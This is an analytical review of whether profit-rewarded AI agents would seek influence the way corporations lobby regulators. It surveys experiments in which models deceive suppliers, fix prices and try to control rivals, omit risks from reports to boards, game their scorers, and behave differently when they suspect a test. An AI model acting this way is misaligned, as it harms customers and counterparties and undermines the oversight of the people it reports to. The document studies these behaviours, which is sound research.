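Thorstad offers some evidence that language models have such restraint. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it refused, giving sensible reasons. This is weak evidence of how a model would behave after being trained on profit. In the simulated trading firm, training changed the model's behaviour more than its written reasoning, so a model's answers may not reveal how it would act.

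According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow agrees that highly intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but points out that disempowering people could close options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to deal with. Gallow argues that nobody can show that agents will seek power in a troubling sense without assuming more about what they want. A developer who rewards an agent for profit supplies part of that assumption. Gallow's point about other agents suggests that such an agent would prefer a friendly regulator to none, since a firm can get licences, tariffs and contracts only from a working government.

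Turner himself has criticised a different step, arguing since 2022 that agents trained by reinforcement learning won't, in general, come to value reward for its own sake. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led it to do so, probably something to do with rubbish and bins. The robot need not come to prefer pressing the reward button to tidying the room. He notes that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people want other things. By the same reasoning, an agent trained on a shop's profit might come to care about full shelves and satisfied customers, with no general wish for profit that would carry over to lobbying.

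Turner has since revised part of this argument because he now thinks he overlooked how much language models know before reinforcement learning begins. A model that already has the idea of reward can think about reward, and training may then strengthen those thoughts. He still predicts that ordinary training won't by itself produce an agent whose main aim is its own reward signal.

Turner's argument doesn't affect the three conditions, because they describe which actions training makes more common, not what the agent values. It also doesn't rule out influence-seeking by a model that plans. The car factory's agent in the first section lobbied to protect its income from cars, and an agent that cared only about full shelves would have a similar reason to oppose a rule that emptied them. It might even want some control over its own training, to stop anyone from removing its concern for shelves.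 But the argument does weaken the inference from the reward to the aim, so a developer who rewarded profit can't tell from that alone what the agent learned to want.

### The agent's regulator

The program or person that scores an agent's attempts in training is somewhat like a regulator. If a developer can't observe profit directly, a second language model might estimate it from the agent's quarterly report. The agent has more information about the business than the scorer does, just as the builder of the power line knew its costs better than the legislature. A report that leaves out a batch of spoiled stock may get a higher score. If so, the policy gradient makes such reports more common.

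Training is more likely to teach an agent to leave bad news out of its reports than to teach it to lobby. The agent writes a report in every attempt, so it always has the opportunity. Its reports vary in what they leave out, so it will sometimes omit bad news by accident. Leaving out a sentence takes no extra effort, and the agent is scored at the end of the same attempt. An agent could therefore learn to influence its scorer in a setting where it would never have learned to influence a government.

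An agent's influence over its scorer most resembles regulatory capture where a regulator depends on the industry for facts. It is less like the other ways in which firms win officials over. Patent examiners were lenient towards law firms that might hire them, but a scoring program can't take a job or campaign money, so the agent has to mislead it, persuade it or tamper with it.

An agent's intent can also differ from a firm's. Carpenter and Moss call a regulator captured only if the industry meant to shift the regulator's decisions. An agent can end up writing slanted reports without aiming to, because training reinforces whatever scored well. From outside, this would look the same as deliberate deception, but the difference matters if the scorer changes. An agent that had only learned to leave out bad news would probably keep doing so, while one that was trying to please the scorer would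 look for whatever the new scorer missed.

A firm that captures its regulator gains income it can spend on keeping the regulator friendly, whereas an agent that fools its scorer gets a higher score, which changes its weights but gives it no money or authority. The developer can also replace the scorer overnight, while a government may need years to reform an agency. But the developer has to notice the problem first. In banking, state supervisors' leniency became visible because federal supervisors examined the same banks under the same rules. A developer can similarly have a second scorer, with access to the company's accounts, score the same attempts and then look for cases where the two disagree.

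She could also avoid the problem by rewarding the agent for the money that reaches the bank account, since there would be no scorer for it to influence. But customers, suppliers and governments affect the balance, so the agent would still have a reason to influence them.

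## How like a corporation is an AI agent in ability, unity and the checks on it?

An AI agent with the same reasons as a firm to influence officials may be better or worse at it than a firm, and easier or harder to stop. Writers have compared corporations with AI for more than a decade, mostly to make a point about one or the other and seldom to predict whether AI agents will lobby.

### Corporations as slow AIs

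Three years after Kuipers described corporations as artificial agents, the computer scientist Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, wrote that people had long been building "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions", such as governments and corporations, to serve them. In a later talk, *Emergences* (2019), he argued that corporations have developed goals of their own, which don't quite match those of their founders, shareholders, staff or customers. He appealed to Ashby's law, a principle from the theory of control: to control something fully, you need at least as many possible states as it has. A large corporation has far more than any one person, so nobody inside it is fully in charge. (A government that only wants a factory to stop polluting a river needs much less than full control, so the law doesn't show that corporations are ungovernable.)

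One of Hillis's examples was lobbying. Corporations can follow the details of bills through Congress in a way no individual can, and he thinks government increasingly responds to them as a result. In the same discussion, the political scientist Robert Axelrod said that a small restaurant won't try to control restaurant regulation but a huge chain can, which fits the finding that large firms are the most likely to lobby.

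In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a December 2017 talk in Leipzig, the science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He distinguished a company's overt goal, such as making cars, from the implicit goal all companies share of bringing in revenue. A company usually earns its revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes it manipulates its surroundings to get the money anyway. Carmakers, he said, pay lobbyists for laws that favour cars over buses and trams, and pay bribes when they can get away with it. This is close to the first three steps of the precedent argument, but Stross wasn't predicting anything about AI agents. He saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming soon.

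Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017) reported his view that technology billionaires were projecting fears about their own businesses onto computers. Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, made the same argument that month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He wrote that corporations lack "insight", the capacity to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. The people who run them have it, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.

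In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) argued that executives and board members don't restrain their companies because the companies pay them in stock options, which gives them "the same reward function as the machine they are asked to govern". As one result, he said, the opioid maker Purdue Pharma successfully lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings they had planned for doctors who prescribed OxyContin. He concluded that AI systems will inherit the objectives of the companies that own them.

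The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepted the resemblance but rejected Chiang's conclusion. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he described corporations and future AI as two kinds of non-human optimiser, alongside evolution. In his example, Facebook's employees all know that people value time with friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He argued that the resemblance doesn't make dangerous AI less likely, just as the likeness between stars and fusion power plants doesn't show that nobody will build a fusion plant.

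The precedent argument runs in the opposite direction from Chiang's. It uses companies as evidence about AI and depends on only one similarity, that both will seek influence when it is profitable.

### Objections to the likeness

Some critics reply that a firm is many people with different aims rather than a single agent, and that what it does depends on how they settle their differences. They add that a profitable firm is usually giving people something they want, because it makes a profit only if customers pay more than its materials, wages and interest cost. The psychologist Alison Gopnik similarly told Hillis that people became healthier and safer on average after industrialisation, when modern corporations and nation states appeared. Hillis answered that this depends on the balance of power, and that technology may be shifting it towards corporations.

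The critics' point about service is a good defence of profit from sales, but it doesn't cover rents, such as the extra money a steelmaker earns for the same steel after a new tariff. An agent rewarded on profit gets the same score for both kinds of profit unless its developer finds a way to tell them apart.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on a reference site with much material on AI safety, questions whether corporations and AI are alike in ability. It argues that a group's advantage over its members depends on whether the task can be split up. Thousands of Boeing engineers can design a far better airliner than any one of them could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, it would have looked for its best player and then played about as well as that person. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a worldwide team that chose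 its moves by vote.

Adding employees does little to improve strategy. Suppose each employee can propose one plan, and the plans score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10. The best of 10 plans will score about 65 on average, the best of 100 about 75, and the best of 1,000 about 82. Even these gains assume that the person in charge can recognise the best plan.

Lobbying involves both kinds of task. Reading bills, tracking hearings and drafting comments are easy to divide among many people, and large companies already do them better than any individual. Deciding whom to approach and guessing what would persuade them are more like chess. An agent would therefore help a small firm with the first kind of task, which large firms already do well. It could beat a large firm on strategy only if its judgement were better than that of the best lobbyists. Neither ability gives a firm access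 to politicians, which seems to be most of what clients pay lobbyists for.

Arbital's entry is about a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Some of its contrasts, such as designing its own organisms, don't apply to an agent that runs a shop, but others apply to much weaker systems.

### Goals, horizons and staff

Firms pursue profit less single-mindedly than the phrase "slow AI" suggests. Arbital points out that an executive may pass up a chance to make the company money because she fears legal trouble or has other things in her life, and that some companies behave as if their managers were lazy. An agent in training has one score and no family or career to weigh against it. If it has learned to pursue profit, it would probably seek influence more steadily than a firm does, but training on profit doesn't guarantee that it will learn this goal.

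The agent's owner is in the same position as O'Reilly's executives. If she keeps the profit, she has the same reason as the agent to welcome a favourable rule. She may catch the agent's mistakes, but she is a weak check on successful lobbying.

Firms usually look further ahead than AI agents. The law lets a company outlive its founders. Stross says the typical life of a company in the S&P 500 has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20, but that is still long enough to benefit from a bill that takes two years to pass. An agent trained on short episodes may have no interest in the bill. This is probably the largest of the differences that make an agent less likely than a firm to seek influence, though a developer could lengthen the agent's horizon.

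A firm also needs people to carry out its plans, and they can refuse or report them. Suppose a dishonest lobbying scheme needs 20 employees, each with a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. Twenty copies of one model have the same weights, so if one goes along with the scheme, probably all 20 will, and the chance of a report may be close to 5%. But if the model reliably refuses, every copy will refuse, and nobody can get around the refusal by giving the task to another copy.

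Companies have already been removing this check on themselves. Hillis notes that employees could once ignore a senseless or unkind policy, and that this is getting harder as companies write their policies into software. But an agent may leave a better record than people do. Investigators needed private messages and bank records to establish what FirstEnergy had paid for, while an agent's owner can store everything it writes, though the record helps only if somebody reads it.

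### Speed and copies

Arbital notes that a corporation has no basic advantage in speed over the people in it, because adding staff doesn't make anyone think faster. Software can read a thousand-page bill far faster than a lobbyist can. Speed matters less in politics than in trading shares, since legislatures keep their own calendars and an official can attend only so many meetings. The larger effect of AI agents is on the cost of starting to lobby, part of which goes on learning which officials and rules matter to the business. If an agent could do that work for a few dollars, lobbying would become worthwhile for many firms that now stay out.

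Cheap drafting by AI agents could also make information capture easier, since an industry would no longer need to be rich to overwhelm an agency with technical material.

A developer can run a thousand copies of an agent, which a company can't do with its best lobbyist. The copies would share the agent's knowledge of a subject but lack the relationships a lobbyist forms over years of working in a senator's office. Copying should therefore help most where officials want facts and least where they want to hear from someone they trust. Officials may also learn to discount a thousand letters that come from one model.

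Copies might also escape the free-riding that holds firms back. Suppose each dollar of lobbying for some rule brings 20 cents to each of ten companies. Together they receive $2 for each dollar spent, but a company that pays alone loses 80 cents, so none of them pays. If ten copies of one agent ran the companies and all aimed at their combined profit, they would spend the money. Arbital describes a hypothetical superintelligence whose copies cooperate perfectly because they share one final goal. Copies that each learned to care about their own company's profit would face the same calculation as the companies. They might still cooperate if each expected the others to reason as it did, but whether such agents would think this way is a guess.

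Rival companies may use copies of the same agent too. When lobbies oppose each other, their efforts partly cancel out, and the official hears both sides. If the steelmakers' agent and the carmakers' agent agreed with each other instead, she would not hear the opposing arguments, and the public could end up paying for a deal that suited both industries. Axelrod observed that corporations in the same industry often cooperate against consumers anyway, which is one reason antitrust law exists.

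### Property, punishment and the owner

In 1844 the British government let anyone register a company for a fee, and a registered company was a legal person separate from its owners. A company can own money, sign contracts and sue. An AI agent that is not a legal person can't hire a lobbying firm, set up a PAC or save its earnings for next year's campaign, so it would have to act through its owner.

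It could do so in two ways. It might recommend that the owner hire a lobbyist, and if she agreed, the disclosure records would look the same as if a consultant had suggested it. Chiang's question of how to stop AI from helping corporations to harm people, reported in Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), is mostly about this case. Or the agent might write to officials from the company's email account without asking. The owner would be responsible for emails she had never read, and disclosure law might not require anyone to report them, since it defines a lobbyist as someone a client pays.

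The law can deter a firm from crime by punishing the individuals who act for it. Suppose a bribe would earn a company $10 million, with a 5% chance of discovery and a $50 million fine. The expected fine is $2.5 million, so a company that cared only about money would pay the bribe. The executive who has to arrange it receives 1% of the company's profit, so she would gain about $75,000 on average. She would also have a 5% chance of going to prison, and most executives would refuse. Arbital makes the general point that legal penalties fall on managers personally, while the gains from a crime go largely to other people.

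An agent scored on the company's profit weighs the expected gain from a bribe against the expected fine, as the company would, but doesn't face prison as an executive does. If investigators are likely to find the bribe only after the episode ends, the fine probably won't lower the agent's score either, so the agent gains from paying. Developers can shut down or retrain an agent far more quickly than a court can try an executive, but that deters only an agent that takes it into account. The owner's liability is a more reliable deterrent, because an owner who could go to prison for what her agent does has a strong reason to limit what it can do.

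Firms depend on people more than agents do. A firm needs staff, and it deals with customers, trading partners, governments and rivals whose people think as fast as its own managers. An agent may run a business with only one owner, electricity, computing and customers, so fewer people can obstruct it by withdrawing their cooperation.

| | Firm | Profit-rewarded agent | Effect on influence-seeking by the agent |
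| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity of goal | Profit, mixed with the aims of managers and staff | One score, but uncertain what the agent learns to want | More likely if it learns to want profit |
| Time horizon | Years or decades | Often a single episode | Less likely, because most favours arrive late |
| Staff who refuse or leak | Many, who decide separately | None; copies tend to decide alike | More likely, unless the model itself refuses |
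| Speed | That of its people | Much faster at reading and drafting | Somewhat more likely, because lobbying costs less |
| Copying | Can't copy a lobbyist | Copies knowledge but not personal contacts | More likely where officials want information |
| Coordination | Firms free-ride on one another | Copies with a shared aim needn't | More likely if the aim is shared; otherwise little change |
| Assets and legal standing | Owns property and signs contracts | Acts through its owner | Less likely to act alone |
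| Liability | Fines, and prison for individuals | Only through its reward or its owner | More likely, especially by unlawful means |
| Dependence on people | Staff, customers, partners | Owner and customers, few or no staff | More likely, though some economists expect restraint |

These effects can't simply be added up, since a short enough horizon could outweigh all the others.

### Does needing people make the powerful restrain themselves?

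Mancur Olson, who explained why small groups organise more easily than large ones, also explained why some tyrants leave their subjects enough to live on. A passing bandit takes everything, because the next bandit would take whatever he left. A bandit who settles down and rules the area does better by taking only part of each harvest, so that people go on planting. Olson said such a ruler has an encompassing interest, meaning he has such a large share in what the whole community produces that he loses by ruining it.

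The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this to an AI that cares nothing for people but wants what they make. In each period it can take everything, which brings S now but only s in each later period, because people produce less. Or it can take a moderate share, T, every time. If δ is the value it puts on a dollar next period compared with a dollar now, it chooses the moderate share when

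δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

Suppose people produce 100 a year, and the AI can take either all 100 now and 20 a year afterwards, or 40 every year. The AI restrains itself if next year's income is worth at least 0.75 times as much to it as this year's, a threshold given by (100 − 40)/(100 − 20). Thompson expects a powerful AI to meet such a threshold easily, because software has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies ahead.

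He also considers AIs that have rivals or can be punished. If people can move to another AI's territory, each AI has a reason to take less. If governments can punish theft at a cost lower than the harm it does, even an AI indifferent to human welfare will trade. And if an AI will get only one chance to take anything, people can refuse to produce more than they need until it pays in advance. In his model, the very worst outcome requires that people have no credible way to punish the AI and nowhere else to go, and that the AI be impatient. Restraint in this sense is a modest comfort, since Thompson accepts that his reasoning also covers an AI that enslaves people and gives them healthcare because it makes them more productive.

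Patience is the weakest of his assumptions. An agent may last a long time, but how much it cares about its future depends on its training. An agent that expected a 40% chance each year that its developer would replace it, and cared about nothing after that, would value next year's income at no more than 60% of this year's, so in the example above it would take everything.

Thompson's AI already rules, and its interest is much broader than that of an agent working for one company. The earlier steel tariff brought steelmakers $30 million and cost everyone else $40 million. An agent rewarded on the steelmakers' profit has no reason to count the $40 million. If its reward also included a share k of everyone else's income, the tariff would be worth 30 − 40k to it in millions of dollars, so it would still gain from the tariff unless k were at least three-quarters. Few interests are nearly that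 broad. Cooperating copies of an agent spread across the whole economy would come closest. They might lobby for fewer tariffs than today's firms do, but they would also have more power over the government than any firm has.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also starts from what the powerful need from people, but its authors expect that need to shrink. In their account, economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't work without them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if no AI tries to seize power. People's losses of economic and political influence can reinforce each other, because whoever gains economic power can use it to shape politics.

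The two arguments differ on whether AI will keep wanting what people produce. Thompson thinks it will, because the AI's time is worth more elsewhere, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one. He adds that an AI with no use for human goods would have little reason to steal, and that people could pay it to limit any harm it did to them. But it is unclear what they would pay with. Even an AI that values people's output may value their land and electricity more. In the example, it takes 40 a year from people who produce 100. If it could earn 50 a year by using their land itself, it would do better to take the land, however patient it was.

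Kulveit and colleagues' argument bears more directly on lobbying, because it applies to governments as they are now. Ansolabehere and colleagues argued that corporate PACs have little influence over American politicians because of small donors. If AI moved income from wages to company profits, individuals would have less to donate, and politicians would have more reason to listen to companies and the agents that advise them.

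## What have AI agents with profit goals done so far?

Researchers have mostly tested AI agents with profit goals in simulated shops and markets, where the agent can influence customers, suppliers, rivals and its own boss. In nearly all of these tests, the researchers instructed an already trained model to make money. Few experiments train a model on the profit it makes, although these are more relevant to the argument from corporate lobbying, which is about how rewards affect an agent.

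### Models trained to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. The simpler of the two training methods works like this for sales:

1. The model reads a real product description from Amazon and writes two pitches for it.
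2. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities, all played by the language model GPT-4o mini, read both pitches and choose one.
3. The researchers keep the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discard the other.
4. Training makes the kept pitch more likely.

In the policy gradient, the winning pitch counts for 1 and the losing pitch for 0. El and Zou's second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the customers thought of the two pitches.

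They then tested each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims. The results for text feedback were:

| Task | Model | Audience preferring the trained model | False claims before training | False claims after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
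| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also counted populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across all the measures, training made the models' behaviour worse in nine cases out of ten, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description listed no material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

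Most of these changes are small. If Llama wrote one pitch per test product, it made false claims in about 23 pitches before training and 27 after. By a standard statistical test, only the two changes on social media are clearly bigger than chance would produce, and they go in opposite directions. The ten measures together are stronger evidence, because chance alone would seldom move nine of them in the same direction.

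El and Zou's summary figures also mix results from different runs. They pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the simpler method and the deceptive marketing figure from text feedback. With the simpler method, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. They also pair a 4.9% gain in votes from Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen.

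El and Zou checked that the gains weren't specific to the simulated customers by showing people pairs of pitches, one from the trained Llama and one from the untrained Llama. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate expected from the simulation.

This experiment shows influence over customers, voters and readers. The campaign statements come closest to influence over rules, since voters choose the people who write laws, but the researchers assigned each candidate and the model had nothing to gain from any policy. Training should teach influence over an audience most easily, because the model writes a message in every attempt and the audience responds at once.

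The trading firm described at the start, whose model also trained on its results, improved through better sales and less waste. One likely reason for the difference is that the firm's profit depended on stock and deliveries, while El and Zou's audience saw only the message. A real seller who falsely describes a phone case as silicone will have some returned, and a reward that counted refunds might teach the model to be more careful.

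### Telling a model to run a vending machine

The best-known test of an agent told only to earn money is a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (2025) measured whether language models could stay coherent over a long job made up of simple tasks, and their performance often deteriorated as the job went on. The paper also noted that the abilities to acquire capital and manage resources have "dual-use potential".

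Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. It goes bankrupt if it fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, but each has its own score.

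The score does not distinguish between ways of earning money. *AutoVend* (2026), which surveys tests of AI agents running online shops, supermarkets and vending machines, finds that most score agents mainly on their final economic outcome, and that this outcome reveals little about why an agent succeeded. The evidence on conduct therefore comes from reading the agents' emails and reasoning, as Andon Labs did for three models in September 2026 in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

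| Model | Average final balance, working alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
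| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

The lies to suppliers were mostly ordinary bargaining tricks. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it reduced the prices it had really paid by about 21% and claimed that an earlier distributor had charged those lower prices.

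Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

The model that earned the most never lied, so the agents did not need to misbehave to make money. But among Anthropic's models, better conduct has twice gone with lower profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour seen in three earlier Claude models, and also earned less. Opus 5.5 stopped forming cartels and earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5. These comparisons can't establish how much profit an agent loses by being honest, because the models differ in many other ways and Opus 5's average was uncertain by about $2,100 either way.

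### Agreements between rivals

Some agents also tried to gain control over their competitors. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a rival into its wholesale customer, describing this as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The plan resembles the influence-seeking in the precedent argument, because the agent wanted lasting influence over someone whose decisions affected its income. Opus 5 similarly sold goods wholesale, offered its rivals discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused.

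Agreements on price were more common. Inc. Russia describes an Arena game in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, 65 cents above cost. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14 to take their customers. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the lower price the next day. Opus 5 itself broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, the third model in the games.

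TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The model later moved towards similar arrangements anyway, such as minimum prices and dividing up the products.

*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) reviews two simpler simulations by economists that produced the same behaviour. In the first, by Han and colleagues, GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. Economic theory predicts that rivals selling the same product will undercut each other until the price is close to cost, but the agents' prices drifted above the competitive level even when they couldn't communicate, and came close to cartel prices when they could. In the second, by Lin and colleagues, the agents chose how much of several products to make and ended up dividing the products among themselves without being told to collude.

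A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, compares models from 2025 in simulated auctions. The agents agreed on minimum prices, enforced them and took turns at the profitable trades. For example, 75% of Grok 4's games scored at least 7 on the post's measure of illegality, compared with 32% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Forum posts are usually checked less than journal articles, but this one's finding that agents often collude without being told to matches the other work.

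Words like "collude" can suggest more than these results show. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses such terms for behaviour that people would call by those names, without implying that the software has intentions. Whether it has intentions makes no difference to a customer who pays $2.15 instead of $1.75, but it matters for predicting what an agent will do. An agent that repeats a familiar business tactic may stop when the situation looks unfamiliar, while an agent planning towards profit would find another way to profit.

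Training can apparently remove the tendency to collude. In the September games, Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. The comparison with Opus 5 isn't quite fair, because a cartel needs at least two willing members and Opus 5.5's rivals didn't collude either. But Opus 5.5 rejected the idea in its own reasoning, even though it had the same goal as Opus 5 of maximising its balance.

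In all of these cases, the agents influenced rivals, and customers bore the cost. Like a tariff, a price agreement earns firms a rent, but they have to enforce it themselves, which is hard. Sol, for example, cheated on its agreement immediately.

### What the agent tells its boss

An agent can also influence the people it works for through what it reports to them. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) put eight models in the role of a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer. In each trial, the model read a document with an ambiguous warning, such as workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters, along with a company expert's reassurance. In some trials, the model was also instructed to maximise the company's profitability. Each model was tested 50 times on every combination of three documents and three versions of the instructions, for a total of 3,600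 trials.

The models recommended telling the board of directors in 74.4% of trials without the profit instruction and 60.5% with it. With the instruction, they also accepted the expert's reassurance 6.8 percentage points more often and rated the same problem as less severe. More than 99% of their written reasoning still acknowledged the risk.

However, the profit instruction included a sentence cautioning against raising routine matters, which could explain some of the drop. In a further test without that sentence, the profit goal still made models 8.3 points more likely to dismiss the warning. But that test measured only dismissals, so the effect of profit alone on reports to the board remains uncertain. Telling models to maximise growth or efficiency raised dismissals by 9.7 points, and telling them to use sound business judgment raised them by 7.2, while a safety goal made almost no difference.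 The cause may therefore be business language in general, with profit as one example.

The effect also depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini became more than 15 points more likely to dismiss the warnings, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 hardly changed.

A board that relies on such an agent is like a regulator that relies on the industry for its facts, because the board never learns about the cases the agent decides not to pass on.

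So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked whose interests an agent serves inside a company. In 5,757 trials, eight models advised a fictional firm on whether to cut a spending programme. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and the forecast was either just above that or $30,000 below. The researchers told every model to be objective, but varied whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

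When the forecast fell short of the target, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cuts 8.1 points larger on a scale from 0 (fund the programme fully) to 100 (cut it completely). The increase was 3.5 points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. When the spending had no effect on operating income, the models did not recommend larger cuts after a shortfall.

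The 3.8-point difference between the chief executive's models and the auditor's is only weak evidence (one-sided p = 0.065). Only five of the eight models responded clearly, and So and Imas had chosen some of the eight because they expected them to respond. A follow-up gives stronger evidence: the response was 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's own supervisor and 4.2 when it belonged to another executive. Telling the model that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not affect its advice removed about 80% of the response.

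These agents weren't seeking profit for the company, since the cuts sacrificed its long-term value. Unlike some managers, an agent has no tastes of its own to indulge at the firm's expense, but it may adopt the interests of the manager it reports to. If it advises on the company's political budget, it might recommend spending that helps the manager more than the company.

### Influence over the people who make the rules

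Nobody seems to have published a test in which a profit-seeking agent could lobby, bribe or petition a rule-maker whose decision would change its income, although a small or recent test could easily have gone unnoticed. An agent in Vending-Bench, for example, can't lobby the city of San Francisco because the simulation has no city government that answers, so the absence of lobbying there is not evidence of restraint.

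The closest case to lobbying comes from the price agreement that Sol proposed and then broke. The Arena let agents complain to a "management", which accepted their messages but never intervened. After Opus 5 matched the price of $2.14, Sol demanded that management fine or disqualify Opus 5, although Sol had broken the agreement first. Sol was asking for a small version of state-enforced price-fixing, one of the favours on Stigler's list. But this is a single incident, and Sol asked the authority to act against one rival under an agreement among the agents, not to change a law.

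Other experiments include rules that the agents cannot influence. According to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), Syrnikov and colleagues found that strict enforcement was needed to curb collusion between agents. If so, such agents would profit from weaker enforcement, which would give them the motive that step 4 of the precedent argument requires. Studies of this kind often involve only two agents and fixed rules of interaction, according to the same review.

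An AI model can affect rules without anyone lobbying. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026), two parties each choose an AI model to negotiate for them, and a regulator sets the market's rules to make the outcome as fair or as efficient as possible. In simulations, releasing a new model can change which rules the regulator prefers, even before anyone uses the model.

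Suppose market A would score 0.8 for fairness and market B 0.7, so the regulator chooses A. A new, more aggressive model then becomes available. Each party could now threaten to switch to it in A, and the bargain they reach there scores only 0.6. The regulator moves to B, where the threat doesn't work and both parties keep using the old models. A developer that preferred B could therefore influence the regulator's choice by releasing such a model. The regulator in these simulations is a calculation, so nobody can persuade or pay it.

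Much more work treats AI as a tool for human lobbyists. The 2023 study *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* had a language model judge whether a bill mattered to a particular company and, if so, draft a letter to the bill's sponsor. The model did part of the lobbying work for an aim the company supplied.

A lobbying firm might go further and use El and Zou's method to train a model on what persuades officials. Their model learned from twenty readers' choices on each of 1,024 items, or about 20,000 choices per task. No lobbyist gets that many answers from members of Congress, so the firm would have to train on simulated officials. This could work to some extent, since the sales pitches that persuaded simulated customers also persuaded real people. But an official who knows that the writer works for an oil company has more reason to be suspicious than a shopper choosing between two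 descriptions of a watch case.

### Prompts, games and real money

The vending machine tests encourage hard dealing. The Vending-Bench 2 prompt tells the agent that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance and that its employer will provide no further help. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model in an earlier round was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the balance. A human employee with those orders might also invent a competing quote. By contrast, when Anthropic had Claude run a real shop, the prompt allowed it to ask people at Andon Labs questions for free, so it could check with someone before doing something doubtful.

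The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 had the same task and behaved very differently. What the models learned before the test must matter too. This blurs the distinction between agents trained to make a profit and agents told to make one. Nobody trains a model on its vending machine profits, but its developer has already trained it on many other tasks, and outsiders usually don't know what those tasks rewarded.

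Models may also behave differently because they realise the setting is artificial. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs' researchers acknowledged that the models in the later Arena games also knew they were in a simulation, and that the test is more useful for individual observations than as a firm basis for comparing models.

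This knowledge could make a model behave worse or better than it would in a real business. A model that thinks the business is a game may bluff as people do in poker, but deal honestly with a real supplier. A model that suspects a safety test may behave better than it would at work. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that this is no reason to dismiss the results, because people can generally tell a game from real life and nobody has shown that current models can.

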